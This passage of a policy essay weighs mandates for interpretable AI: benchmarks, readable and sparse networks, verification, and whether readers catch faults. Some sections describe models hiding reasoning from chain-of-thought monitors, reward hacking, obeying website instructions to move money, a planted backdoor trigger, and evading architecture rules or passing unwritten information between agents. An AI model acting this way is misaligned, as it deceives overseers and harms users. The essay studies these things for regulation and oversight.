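Broader comparisons do find a gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets used in earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. The benchmark includes one modern readable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). An EBM draws a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value adds to the prediction, and then sums the results. It may also include terms for pairs of inputs. A loan officer could look up the effect of an applicant's income on its curve, but a model with 100 inputs has 100 curves, which is far more to read than a five-line score.

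TabArena rates models with Elo, the system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model should do better on about 10 of 11 datasets. The table uses ratings that Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied from the official board in June 2026. The last column converts each lead or deficit into a probability.

| Model | Kind | Elo rating | Chance of beating the EBM on a dataset |
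|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1673 | 91% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1433 | 72% |
| EBM | Sum of readable curves | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | Many trees voting | 1171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 962 | 14% |

Boosted trees are sequences of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It can make predictions from a new table of past cases without further training.

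Elo measures how often one model beats another, but not by how much. TabArena also reports improvability, which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines as the average percentage a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. *xRFM* (2025) lists TabArena improvability as 24.6% for the EBM and 11.1% for CatBoost, another boosted-tree model. If the best model picks out the defaulter in 90 of every 100 pairs of applicants, then at those rates CatBoost would be right in about 89 pairs and the EBM in about 87. That difference is small for one applicant, but a bank with millions of customers would notice it.

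In other studies, the gap between tabular foundation models and boosted trees varies in size. In *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), foundation models typically gained less than one percentage point over boosted trees, though the test covered only four datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores on 49 datasets of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for the boosted-tree model XGBoost.

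*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a foundation model to choose which combinations of features an EBM should include. The resulting EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, though TabPFN came first. An unreadable model helped to build a readable one, which is a reason for a mandate to restrict the models that organisations deploy but not those they experiment with.

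Developers can also make part of a foundation model readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer with one that predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing ones. A lender could then see which past borrowers had most influenced a refusal, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant, because the earlier layers remain unreadable.

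A regulator would struggle to choose one kind of readable model to approve. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the leaders at predicting quantities, such as a price. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took much longer to train.

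These benchmarks could overstate how much accuracy readable models lose, because they compare models on fixed tables. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the results of different methods varied by at most 1% on a given version of the data. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. TabArena does not test that kind of improvement, and it leaves out data that change over time, as lending data do when economic conditions change.

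Still, an outright ban would sacrifice more accuracy now than in 2018, when Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. Her claim concerned tables with meaningful columns, and foundation models now lead on that kind of data. A conditional ban would adapt to this change automatically, but it would apply to fewer and fewer lenders if the accuracy gap kept growing.

### A dangerous pattern that improves the score

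A model's faults can also raise its accuracy score. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The best, a neural network, ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a model made of readable rules, fitted to the same data, contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

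The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have denied them that treatment. The researchers assumed that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and that it might have learned others they could not see. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower score.

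Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using data on 14,199 patients and a forerunner of the EBM. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also treated chest pain and heart disease as signs of low risk, probably for similar reasons. Doctors could correct these terms directly. This time the readable model was at least as accurate as a random forest, ranking about 86% of pairs correctly compared with 85%.

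The correction would lower the model's benchmark score. Patients with asthma did die less often in the old records, so a model that ignores this predicts deaths in those records slightly less accurately. Some of a rival model's extra accuracy could come from patterns like this, so the 24.6% figure for the EBM does not simply measure harm to the people a model scores.

### Two economic objections

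*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines when a regulator should limit firms to simple models. In its theory, a lender and a regulator have somewhat different goals; for instance, the regulator might care more about the gap in approvals between groups. The regulator can fully understand a simple model but can learn only a few facts about a complex one.

"Unpacking the Black Box: Regulating Algorithmic Decisions" finds that restricting lenders to simple models is worse than auditing complex ones if the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's and complex models predict sufficiently better. The audit also has to measure the disputed outcome, such as the gap in approval rates between groups, because a general summary of which inputs matter most on average leaves the lender room to misbehave. In American consumer credit data, complex models under a targeted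 audit did better than simple transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

This is a strong argument against an outright ban in lending, where regulators know which harms to measure. It is weaker when the concern is hidden behaviour. The regulator in the theory knows where the conflict of interest lies and can target the audit at it, but nobody could target an audit at the contractor's backdoor without suspecting that it existed.

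In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) object that simple models can hurt disadvantaged people. They assume that a full set of facts determines a loan applicant's chance of repaying, so group membership adds no further information. They also assume that one group has worse facts on average. A simple model ignores some of the facts and gives the same score to everyone who matches on the rest.

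Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants only on whether they have a regular salary, and all of them do. 90% of applicants with a clean payment record repay, but only 60% of those with missed payments do.

| Group | Clean record | Missed payments | Average chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 48 | 12 | 84% |
| Disadvantaged | 20 | 20 | 75% |

Reducing payment records to a score creates an incentive to discriminate. A lender that has only the score can improve its predictions by favouring the advantaged group, whereas an applicant's group would add no information if the lender knew the payment records.

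Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that there is always a more complex rule that is both more accurate and more equitable. Suppose the lender can make 50 loans. If it picks at random from the 100 applicants with equal scores, 80.4% of borrowers repay, and the disadvantaged group gets 20 loans on average. If it first lends to the 20 disadvantaged applicants with clean records and then picks 30 of the others at random, 82.8% repay, and the disadvantaged group gets 27.5 loans on average.

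That better rule uses group membership, which American lending law generally forbids for characteristics such as race and sex. A more ordinary complex model would use payment records and ignore group membership. It would pick 50 of the 68 applicants with clean records, and 90% of them would repay, but the disadvantaged group would get only about 15 loans. The theorem proves that a better complex rule exists, but not that a lender freed from a mandate would use one or be allowed to.

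### Readable networks for images and language

A points score cannot recognise a bird in a photograph or write a computer program. A mandate covering these tasks would have to allow some kind of neural network, so researchers have tried to build networks whose workings people can follow.

One approach is to make a network base its answers on named concepts. The image classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) first estimates features that people have labelled, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then identifies a bird's species from those estimates alone. The best version was right about 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. A person can correct a wrong feature and see how the answer changes, but the part that turns pixels into features is still a black box.

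Language is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might express. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that matches ordinary models at sorting texts into categories. To write fluent text, however, the model also needs internal values that have no labels. The researchers train it to keep the named concepts out of these values, but a regulator could not rule out that other important information passes through them. In February 2026, the American start-up Guide Labs released an eight-billion-parameter language model based on similar ideas and claimed that it had about 90% of the capability of comparable models.

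In an ordinary transformer, each internal unit connects to thousands of others. To make a model's calculations easier to trace, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all of these connections are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). They then deleted every part a model did not need for one simple task, such as closing a quotation in a program with the same kind of mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough for a person to follow. For the quotation task, one unit detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later step copied that information to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

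Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same capability. Their sparse models are also far weaker than current chatbots, and the researchers have traced only simple behaviour in them. Requiring networks of this kind would amount to banning useful language models. The method may be more valuable for studying small models than as a standard for commercial ones.

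### Proving what a network will do

A regulator might accept an unreadable network if somebody could prove that it behaves safely. Researchers test programs that produce such proofs in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). A typical task is to prove that a network's answer for a particular image will stay the same after any small change to the pixels.

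One standard test uses networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Verifiers can prove statements about these networks that cover a whole range of situations, for example that the network will never advise a certain turn when the other aircraft is in a given region. The competition has also included an image network with about 138 million parameters, but tested it only on very small changes to single images. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had more than 1,000 times as many parameters.

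Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because nobody can write a formula for "gives no harmful advice", whereas engineers can write down a specification for the collision networks. Proving that a language model's answer stays the same after a tiny change to its internal numbers would provide very little evidence about whether the answer was safe.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

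This approach does not have to restrict the model class. For example, an unreadable network could propose a plan for running a power grid and a proof that the plan never overloads a line. A much simpler program could check the proof and reject the plan if the proof failed. This resembles the simple guard on an unmanned aircraft, except that the network has to supply evidence before it acts.

Critics doubt that formal verification can work outside narrow engineering tasks. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof applies only to the mathematical model, and that nobody can model people, biology or whole societies accurately enough for a strong guarantee about the real world. A proof that a proposed drug harms nobody would need a reliable model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building the world model is difficult,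 and suggest that AI systems could help with it. They also consider a proof based on explicit assumptions better than testing, since others can examine the assumptions. That is a fair reply for power grids, where the physics is well known, but it offers little for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend mainly on what people do with its answers.

### What a ban on recurrence would give up

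Published evidence suggests that banning looped transformers would sacrifice much less accuracy and capability than requiring networks to be readable or provably safe. Raschka describes the savings from looping in several recent models.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice for each token. This takes roughly as much calculation as 44 separate layers, so the main saving is in memory. About a quarter of its three billion parameters convert between text and internal numbers, and the rest are in the layers. With 44 separate layers of the same size, the model would have about 5.25 billion parameters, or 75% more. Its developers found that running the layers a third time brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

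More loops help with some tasks and not others. Geiping and colleagues' model stopped improving on a test of everyday common sense after about eight loops, but continued to improve on mathematics and programming. Raschka reports another experiment in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its answers to multi-step mathematical problems. A ban on loops would therefore mostly affect reasoning, which is also the ability that makes overseers worry about loops.

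The best estimate of the overall loss of efficiency from giving up looping comes from *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that compares looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of calculation per token. According to Raschka, *SMELT* estimates that a model which runs half of its layers twice needs 6.8% to 18% less computing power in training to reach the same performance. A developer who gave up looping would need about 7% to 22% more. If the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, the developer would fall three to eight weeks behind. The estimate relies on fitted curves and on models much smaller than the largest commercial ones, and companies may have better unpublished methods.

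A ban on full latent reasoning could eventually lead to a greater loss of capability. The tenfold efficiency gain suggested in Delaney and colleagues' survey would equal about 20 months of growth at the same rate. No published model comes close to that gain. In an August 2026 experiment that Raschka describes, a one-billion-parameter model passed its final internal numbers to the next step along with each written token. It solved mathematical problems with shorter written reasoning and no loss of accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

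## Whether people find the faults of a model they can read

When a lender gives up accuracy to use a readable model, this provides protection only if somebody reads the model and notices what is wrong with it. A program can search a small decision tree for rare exceptions, but most people who work with a model are loan officers, judges or doctors who look at one case at a time. Experiments on whether such readers catch a model's mistakes have had mostly disappointing results.

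### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. In each group, some people saw the model's formula and the rest saw only its predictions. Everyone priced the same apartments and, with one exception, saw the same predictions, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

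In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced both much too high. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Participants who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the mistake.

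But people who saw the formula corrected that prediction less than people who did not. The table gives the results of all four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Worse |
| Second | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American ones | Worse |
| Third | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
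| Fourth, no warning | 397 | Shorter task | Worse |
| Fourth, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference |

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although following the model would have made them more accurate. In the first two experiments, people with no model priced one of the odd apartments more accurately than people with a model. A wrong prediction seems to shift people's estimates towards it whether or not they can see how the model produced it.

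Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they paid less attention to the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message directed people to the unusual rooms. The message also helped people with the black box. In this task, a rule requiring warnings about unusual cases would have helped more than one requiring a visible formula.

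### Schools, houses and bicycles

The apartment experiments tested only linear models, and only on members of the public. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested more kinds of model on people who worked in relevant fields. In one study, 168 people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

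Each participant worked with one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest. Some of the black boxes came with post-hoc explanations from SHAP. Participants had to say what the model would predict for a particular student or house, and which input mattered most to the model overall.

On average, the readable models and the black boxes did not differ significantly on either task. People also found the readable models more confusing. Many of those with a decision tree chose the question at the top, or one at the end of a branch, as the most important input, despite instructions to the contrary.

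These results count against the idea that certain model classes are readable for everyone. They are weaker evidence about finding faults, because Bell and colleagues tested whether people understood what a model would do, not whether they could tell that it was wrong. All participants, including those given a black box, also saw a list of the inputs that mattered most. The studies took about ten minutes, and the answers had no consequences.

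More recent experiments use curve-based models like the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a city's residents would rent in a given hour. Those who saw the model's curves were wrong by 108.8 bicycles on average, compared with 115.9 for those who did not, a gap that chance could easily explain. Seeing the curves also did not significantly change whether people chose to use the model, but letting them adjust its predictions did.

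Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so reading the model may have a modest benefit that their experiment did not detect. Participants also had little reason to look for faults, since the model was reasonably good and most of them could not beat it.

In a follow-up study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) fitted an EBM to too little data, which gave it implausible curves, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds. They told 42 participants that the model was imperfect, gave them 16 practice cases with feedback, and later asked them to pick out the parts of the curves where it was most wrong. Participants chose correctly from six possible answers about 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. If each person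 either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew the answer to about one in five questions.

These participants predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with its 121. But they also had the practice cases and their own common sense about cycling in bad weather, and Kruschel and colleagues had no comparison group that used a black box. These preliminary results suggest that ordinary readers can find some faults when they know there are faults to find, but that they miss most of them.

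### The reader a mandate needs

Supporters of a mandate can reply that it relies on auditors and developers, who study the model itself, with more time and for a different purpose than someone pricing an apartment. In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom fault themselves by reading the formula, and used it to design the odd apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Doctors reading a pneumonia model likewise noticed that it treated asthma as a good sign.

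Experiments with professionals only partly support this reply. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings with help from a neural network. In one version of the task, the scorers saw only the network's detections. In another, they also saw its confidence scores and the signals that had influenced it most. When they used the network to check scoring they had already done, the extra information improved their median performance at finding individual disturbances by about 30%, though checking took longer.

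This shows that experts can make good use of information about a model, but it does not clearly support a mandate. The extra information included a post-hoc explanation of a neural network, the kind of account Rudin distrusts, and a strict mandate would have banned the network. The sample of eight people was also very small. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier study in which inexperienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

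The case for relying on expert readers therefore rests more on examples such as the asthma rule than on controlled comparisons. The examples are still persuasive, because an auditor can look up how a linear model treats bathrooms. Doubt remains about everyday use. A lender that gives its loan officers a points score has no good reason to expect them to catch errors in the score, so someone else would have to examine it before anyone uses it.

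### A points score with an opaque input

Even an expert auditor may miss a fault that lies outside the part that the mandate makes readable. Liu and colleagues' seven-line loan score, for example, relies partly on an external risk rating that someone else calculates.

The applicant who scored six points has a 74.0% risk of default and a rating of 68. If the rating were 80 and everything else stayed the same, the total would be two points and the risk about 41%. If the lender refuses everyone above 50%, the rating decides whether this applicant is refused. The applicant can check the addition by hand but cannot check the rating.

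Suppose a neural network produces the rating. A mandate that covered only the final score would not restrict the network, so the contractor who wanted to plant a backdoor could put it there. The network would then give a rating of 90 to any application with the secret pattern of 64 answers. The final score would correctly give no points for a rating of 90, and somebody reading its seven lines would find nothing wrong.

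The readable part does limit the damage, because the rating can change the total by at most four points. An applicant with young accounts, frequent late payments and half the card limit used would still score four points with a perfect rating. That corresponds to a 58.6% risk, so the lender would refuse the loan. An opaque input that carries fewer points can change fewer decisions.

The network could also bring in a protected characteristic without naming it. If it gave lower ratings to people from certain postcodes, and those postcodes tracked race, the score would treat people differently by race even though none of its lines mentions race or address. Bell and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem when they prepared their housing models. American postcodes were always the most important input, and the researchers removed them because they correlate strongly with race. They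 could see the problem because the postcode was an input to their own models, but it would have been much harder to see inside a rating bought from another company.

Ordinary inputs can act as stand-ins too. The average age of someone's accounts partly reflects the person's own age, since a 20-year-old cannot have held a card for 15 years. An auditor can read that line of the score without realising this. To measure its effect, the auditor would need to compare the score's decisions for younger and older applicants, which works just as well on a black box.

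### Bad data and long formulas

A fault can also come from the data used to fit a model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) examines models that predict heart disease from a large American telephone survey. Earlier studies had reported high accuracy because two of the inputs reflected things that happen after a diagnosis. Those inputs would be of little help in screening, which is meant to find people who do not yet have a diagnosis. Without the two inputs, a readable model did as well as boosted trees and tabular foundation models.

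Reading the formula would help an auditor find this sort of fault, because the two inputs would stand out. But the auditor would also need to know when each answer was recorded, which no formula shows. Bell and colleagues found a similar fault in their school data, where the counts of absences and failed classes included the year whose result the models were predicting. They found it by examining the data before fitting any model. The fault made both the readable models and the black boxes look more accurate.

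A model's size can also hide its faults. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what a model would predict and how its prediction would change if an input changed. The models were kinds that researchers usually consider interpretable, but people made more mistakes as the number of steps in the calculation grew.

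Under certain assumptions, a simple check can catch a backdoor's trigger in the 1,000-leaf decision tree, but the tree is far too large for most people to read carefully. At one minute per leaf, an auditor would need nearly 17 hours to go through it once. A program could search the tree much faster, but someone would first have to specify what counts as a fault. For example, a program that counts approvals for people with a recent bankruptcy will not detect that the tree treats asthma as a good sign.

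### What written reasoning leaves out

With language models, people read the chain of thought instead of the network's parameters, which are much harder to follow. But a monitor can learn from the chain of thought only if the model writes down what influenced its answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning shows what affected its answer by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its text mentions the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used this test and found that models can leave out or disguise reasoning that affected their answers.

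*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures how often this happens in 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer, and distinguishes the chain of thought from the final answer shown to the user.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
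| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the final answers would have found an acknowledgement in about a third of cases, compared with nearly 88% for someone reading the chains of thought. This is strong evidence for giving monitors access to the reasoning, and it suggests monitors would lose a lot under an architecture that removes it. Even so, about one influenced answer in eight had no acknowledgement in the chain of thought.

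The results behind these averages varied widely between models and between types of hint. For some combinations of model and hint, the model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in more than 90% of cases. A monitor that works well on one model may therefore do badly on another, as OpenAI found when it compared Astra with its predecessor.

Hint tests are also limited evidence about dangerous behaviour. Korbak and colleagues point out that these tests typically use simple questions and do not separate reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. A model can follow a hint in a single step, so it does not need to mention the hint. Planning a long attack on a computer system takes many steps, so a model may need to write down some of its reasoning.

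### Text that a model needs for its answer

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) bases an argument on a distinction from earlier research by Emmons and colleagues. Sometimes a model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer, and sometimes the chain of thought is a rationalisation that the model could have left out or changed without affecting the answer. Emmons and colleagues found that current models report their steps faithfully in the first case but not reliably in the second.

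In the 500-round arithmetic problem, for example, a model that can do only 60 rounds before writing has to put intermediate results in its text, and an error in one would normally lead to a wrong answer. But if the same model picks option B in a quiz because of a hint, it can write a different reason for its choice and still pick B.

Schulz uses this to propose a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model cannot carry out a particular dangerous task, such as escaping from a server, without writing out the steps. The developer then shows that a monitor would catch those steps in the text. The text need not be a complete or accurate record of what the model does. It can include irrelevant reasoning and leave out harmless work, as long as the model has to write out the dangerous work in a form the monitor can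 recognise.

Monitoring has already been useful without such a strict argument. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit a flaw in their training or manipulate data often write this plainly in their reasoning, using phrases such as "Let's hack". Others have written that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Monitors that read this reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions. Researchers have also used the reasoning to discover that a model had detected it was being tested, or that a test was faulty.

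An imperfect monitor is much better than none. If a model misbehaved ten times and the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching it each time, the chance of missing all ten would be less than one in 1,000. False alarms also matter less than one might expect, because a developer can sometimes have the model try again.

However, the calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and the hint tests suggest that they often are not. A model that rarely mentions one type of influence will probably leave it out on the tenth occasion as well as the first. More monitoring of the same text then adds very little, and the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as a record of the model's actions.

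A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is also much weaker evidence than an incriminating one, because a model may intend to cheat without needing to write about it. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety on tasks that do not require written reasoning. They regard it as an open question whether the most serious harms require such reasoning, but they think many probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

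Whether a task requires a model to write out its reasoning also changes from one model to the next. Astra can solve much longer mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing anything down, so a developer could not assume that Astra would need to write text for a dangerous task just because the older model did. The developer would have to test the first half of Schulz's argument again for every new model, even if the monitor, the text and the architecture stayed the same.

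## Whether a rule can define a model class and be enforced

A rule based on tests requires developers to test every new model. A rule about architecture could save some of that work, since a regulator could accept or reject a design before anyone trained it. But the rule would have to define the forbidden design precisely enough that a company could not evade it by describing the same dangerous design differently. Inspectors would also need a way to check which design a company was using.

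### Rules about methods and rules about results

In research on regulation, a design standard is a rule about how something must be made, and a performance standard is a rule about the results it must achieve. A car-safety law that requires a belt in every seat is a design standard, while one that limits the force on a dummy's chest in a crash test is a performance standard. Architecture rules are design standards and outcome rules are performance standards, so older research on regulation is relevant to the choice between them.

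Much of that research comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Performance standards leave firms free to find better methods, which helps where methods change fast. They work only if the regulator can measure the result, preferably before any harm occurs. Design standards work better where nobody can measure the result at a reasonable cost, but experts know a method that achieves it and that most firms can use. In 2003, Coglianese and David Lazer described another option, management-based regulation, for industries that meet neither condition. Each firm writes its own plan for controlling hazards, follows it, and lets outsiders check. Food-safety law often works this way.

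A performance standard therefore suits a gap in a lender's approval rates, which a regulator can measure. A limit on the model class makes more sense against a planted backdoor, which tests would probably miss. Frontier language models are harder to classify, because tests for rare hidden behaviour are unreliable and nobody has shown that a particular limit on depth would prevent it. Under Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, these models would be candidates for management-based regulation, which is roughly what some American states have adopted.

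Performance standards can fail badly when a product behaves differently in testing than in use. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examined the best-known case, Volkswagen's diesel cars, in *The Law of the Test* (2017). American regulators limited the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions and measured them in a laboratory with a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

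This is a good argument for adding a design rule, but the United States already had one. The law banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's pollution controls in normal driving, and required manufacturers to declare any software that adjusted the controls. Volkswagen did not declare its software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Outsiders can get hold of a car and test it this way, but they cannot do the same with a language model that never leaves the company.

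A restricted-model mandate also conflicts with technology neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technology over another. One reason for the principle is that companies can switch techniques to escape a law. The preamble to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives this reason for protecting people regardless of the technique used. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, but the final Act moved towards neutrality by replacing the list with a general definition.

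Supporters of a mandate can reasonably reply that neutrality makes sense if regulators can judge the result equally well whatever technique a company uses, but that the technique partly determines whether anyone can observe hidden behaviour at all.

### Defining a small model

Premise 4, that a rule can define the class and an authority can enforce it, is easiest to defend for small models. "At most five questions, each worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5" is an exact definition, and a short program could check whether a model meets it.

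A rule that names a kind of model without limiting its size would achieve very little. A lender whose application form has 64 yes-or-no questions could in principle rewrite its neural network as a decision tree with a separate leaf for each of the 2^64 possible sets of answers. Nobody could store that tree, but smaller versions are practical and would still count as decision trees. A cap of 1,000 leaves would exclude all but the smallest of them. The cap would also have to cover every step between the applicant's raw data and the decision. Otherwise the lender could use the network to produce one of the tree's inputs, such as a risk rating from an outside company.

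A conditional ban must also define "performs equally well", because the phrase has no exact meaning in a test on a limited number of people. Suppose the lender tries both models on 1,000 past applicants, and the network is right 80% of the time and the points score 78%. Chance alone could move either figure by about 2.5 points, so the test does not clearly show that the network is better. With 100,000 applicants, that margin would be about a quarter of a point, and the same two-point gap would be convincing.

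Many cases therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. A small lender will usually have to use the points score if it must prove that its network is better, but can usually keep the network if the regulator must prove that the two are equal. A statute could settle this by fixing the margin, the size of the test and who bears the burden, but Rudin's proposals don't specify any of these.

### The same network with and without a loop

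Language models raise a harder problem of definition. Suppose a developer's model runs a block of 40 layers three times for each token, and a new law bans recurrence, which it defines as feeding a model's internal numbers back through the same layers.

The developer rewrites the program as a list of 120 layers, in which layers 41 to 80 and layers 81 to 120 are copies of the first 40. No number passes through the same layer twice, so the model complies with the law. But it still gives the same output for every input and does the same amount of computation between output tokens. The only drawback is that the copies take up extra memory, and the developer can avoid that by having all three sets of layers use the same stored parameters.

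The legislature could respond by banning repeated parameters. The developer could then briefly train the three copies separately so that they differed slightly, and the law would have to specify how much they must differ to count as separate layers. A court might help by looking at the substance of the design. American patent law has a similar doctrine, under which a product can infringe a patent if it does substantially the same thing in substantially the same way to get the same result. This approach might cover the exact copies, but it would not cover 120 layers that were separate from the start, which could do just as much hidden reasoning.

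The ban would also cover harmless models. The table applies Redwood Research's rough formula for opaque serial depth to a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, which gives about 86 steps per layer.

| Design | Layers of work per token | Approximate depth | Ban on recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-layer block run four times | 40 | 3,440 | Forbidden |
| 60 separate layers | 60 | 5,160 | Allowed |
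| 40-layer block run three times | 120 | 10,320 | Forbidden |
| The same block written out as 120 layers | 120 | 10,320 | Allowed |

A ban on recurrence would outlaw the shallowest model in the table and allow one of the two deepest. A law could still account for how easily loops can be added later by counting the most loops a model can usefully run, regardless of how many the developer intends to use. It would then cap depth instead of banning recurrence.

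### A precedent from gun law

In the federal assault weapons ban of 1994, the United States tried to define a dangerous class of guns by their features. Congress wanted to ban military-style guns and leave hunting rifles alone, although many of both are semi-automatic, meaning they fire one shot for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves. It banned some guns by name, along with any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher.

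Manufacturers removed features such as the bayonet mount and flash suppressor and kept selling rifles that fired the same ammunition just as fast. The definition was clear enough to enforce, but most of the features it listed had little effect on how many people a gun could kill.

The same law limited new magazines to ten rounds. This came closer to limiting the danger itself, because a gunman with smaller magazines has to reload more often. But Congress exempted the millions of larger magazines that people already owned. Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department's research institute concluded that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure. Congress let the ban expire that September.

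A ban on recurrence resembles the list of features, and a cap on depth resembles the limit on magazines. The cap is the better rule because a developer cannot satisfy it by redescribing the same computation. But exempting existing models would weaken the cap, particularly if anyone could download them.

### Ways round a cap

The measure of depth misses extra work within each layer and some unwritten communication between agents, so a cap on depth would miss them too. A language model stores some of its internal numbers for each token it has read, to avoid recomputing them. Redwood Research warns that agents could share parts of this store and so exchange worrying amounts of unwritten information while adding only slightly to the measured depth. A law that capped depth would therefore need a separate provision on what agents may pass to one another.

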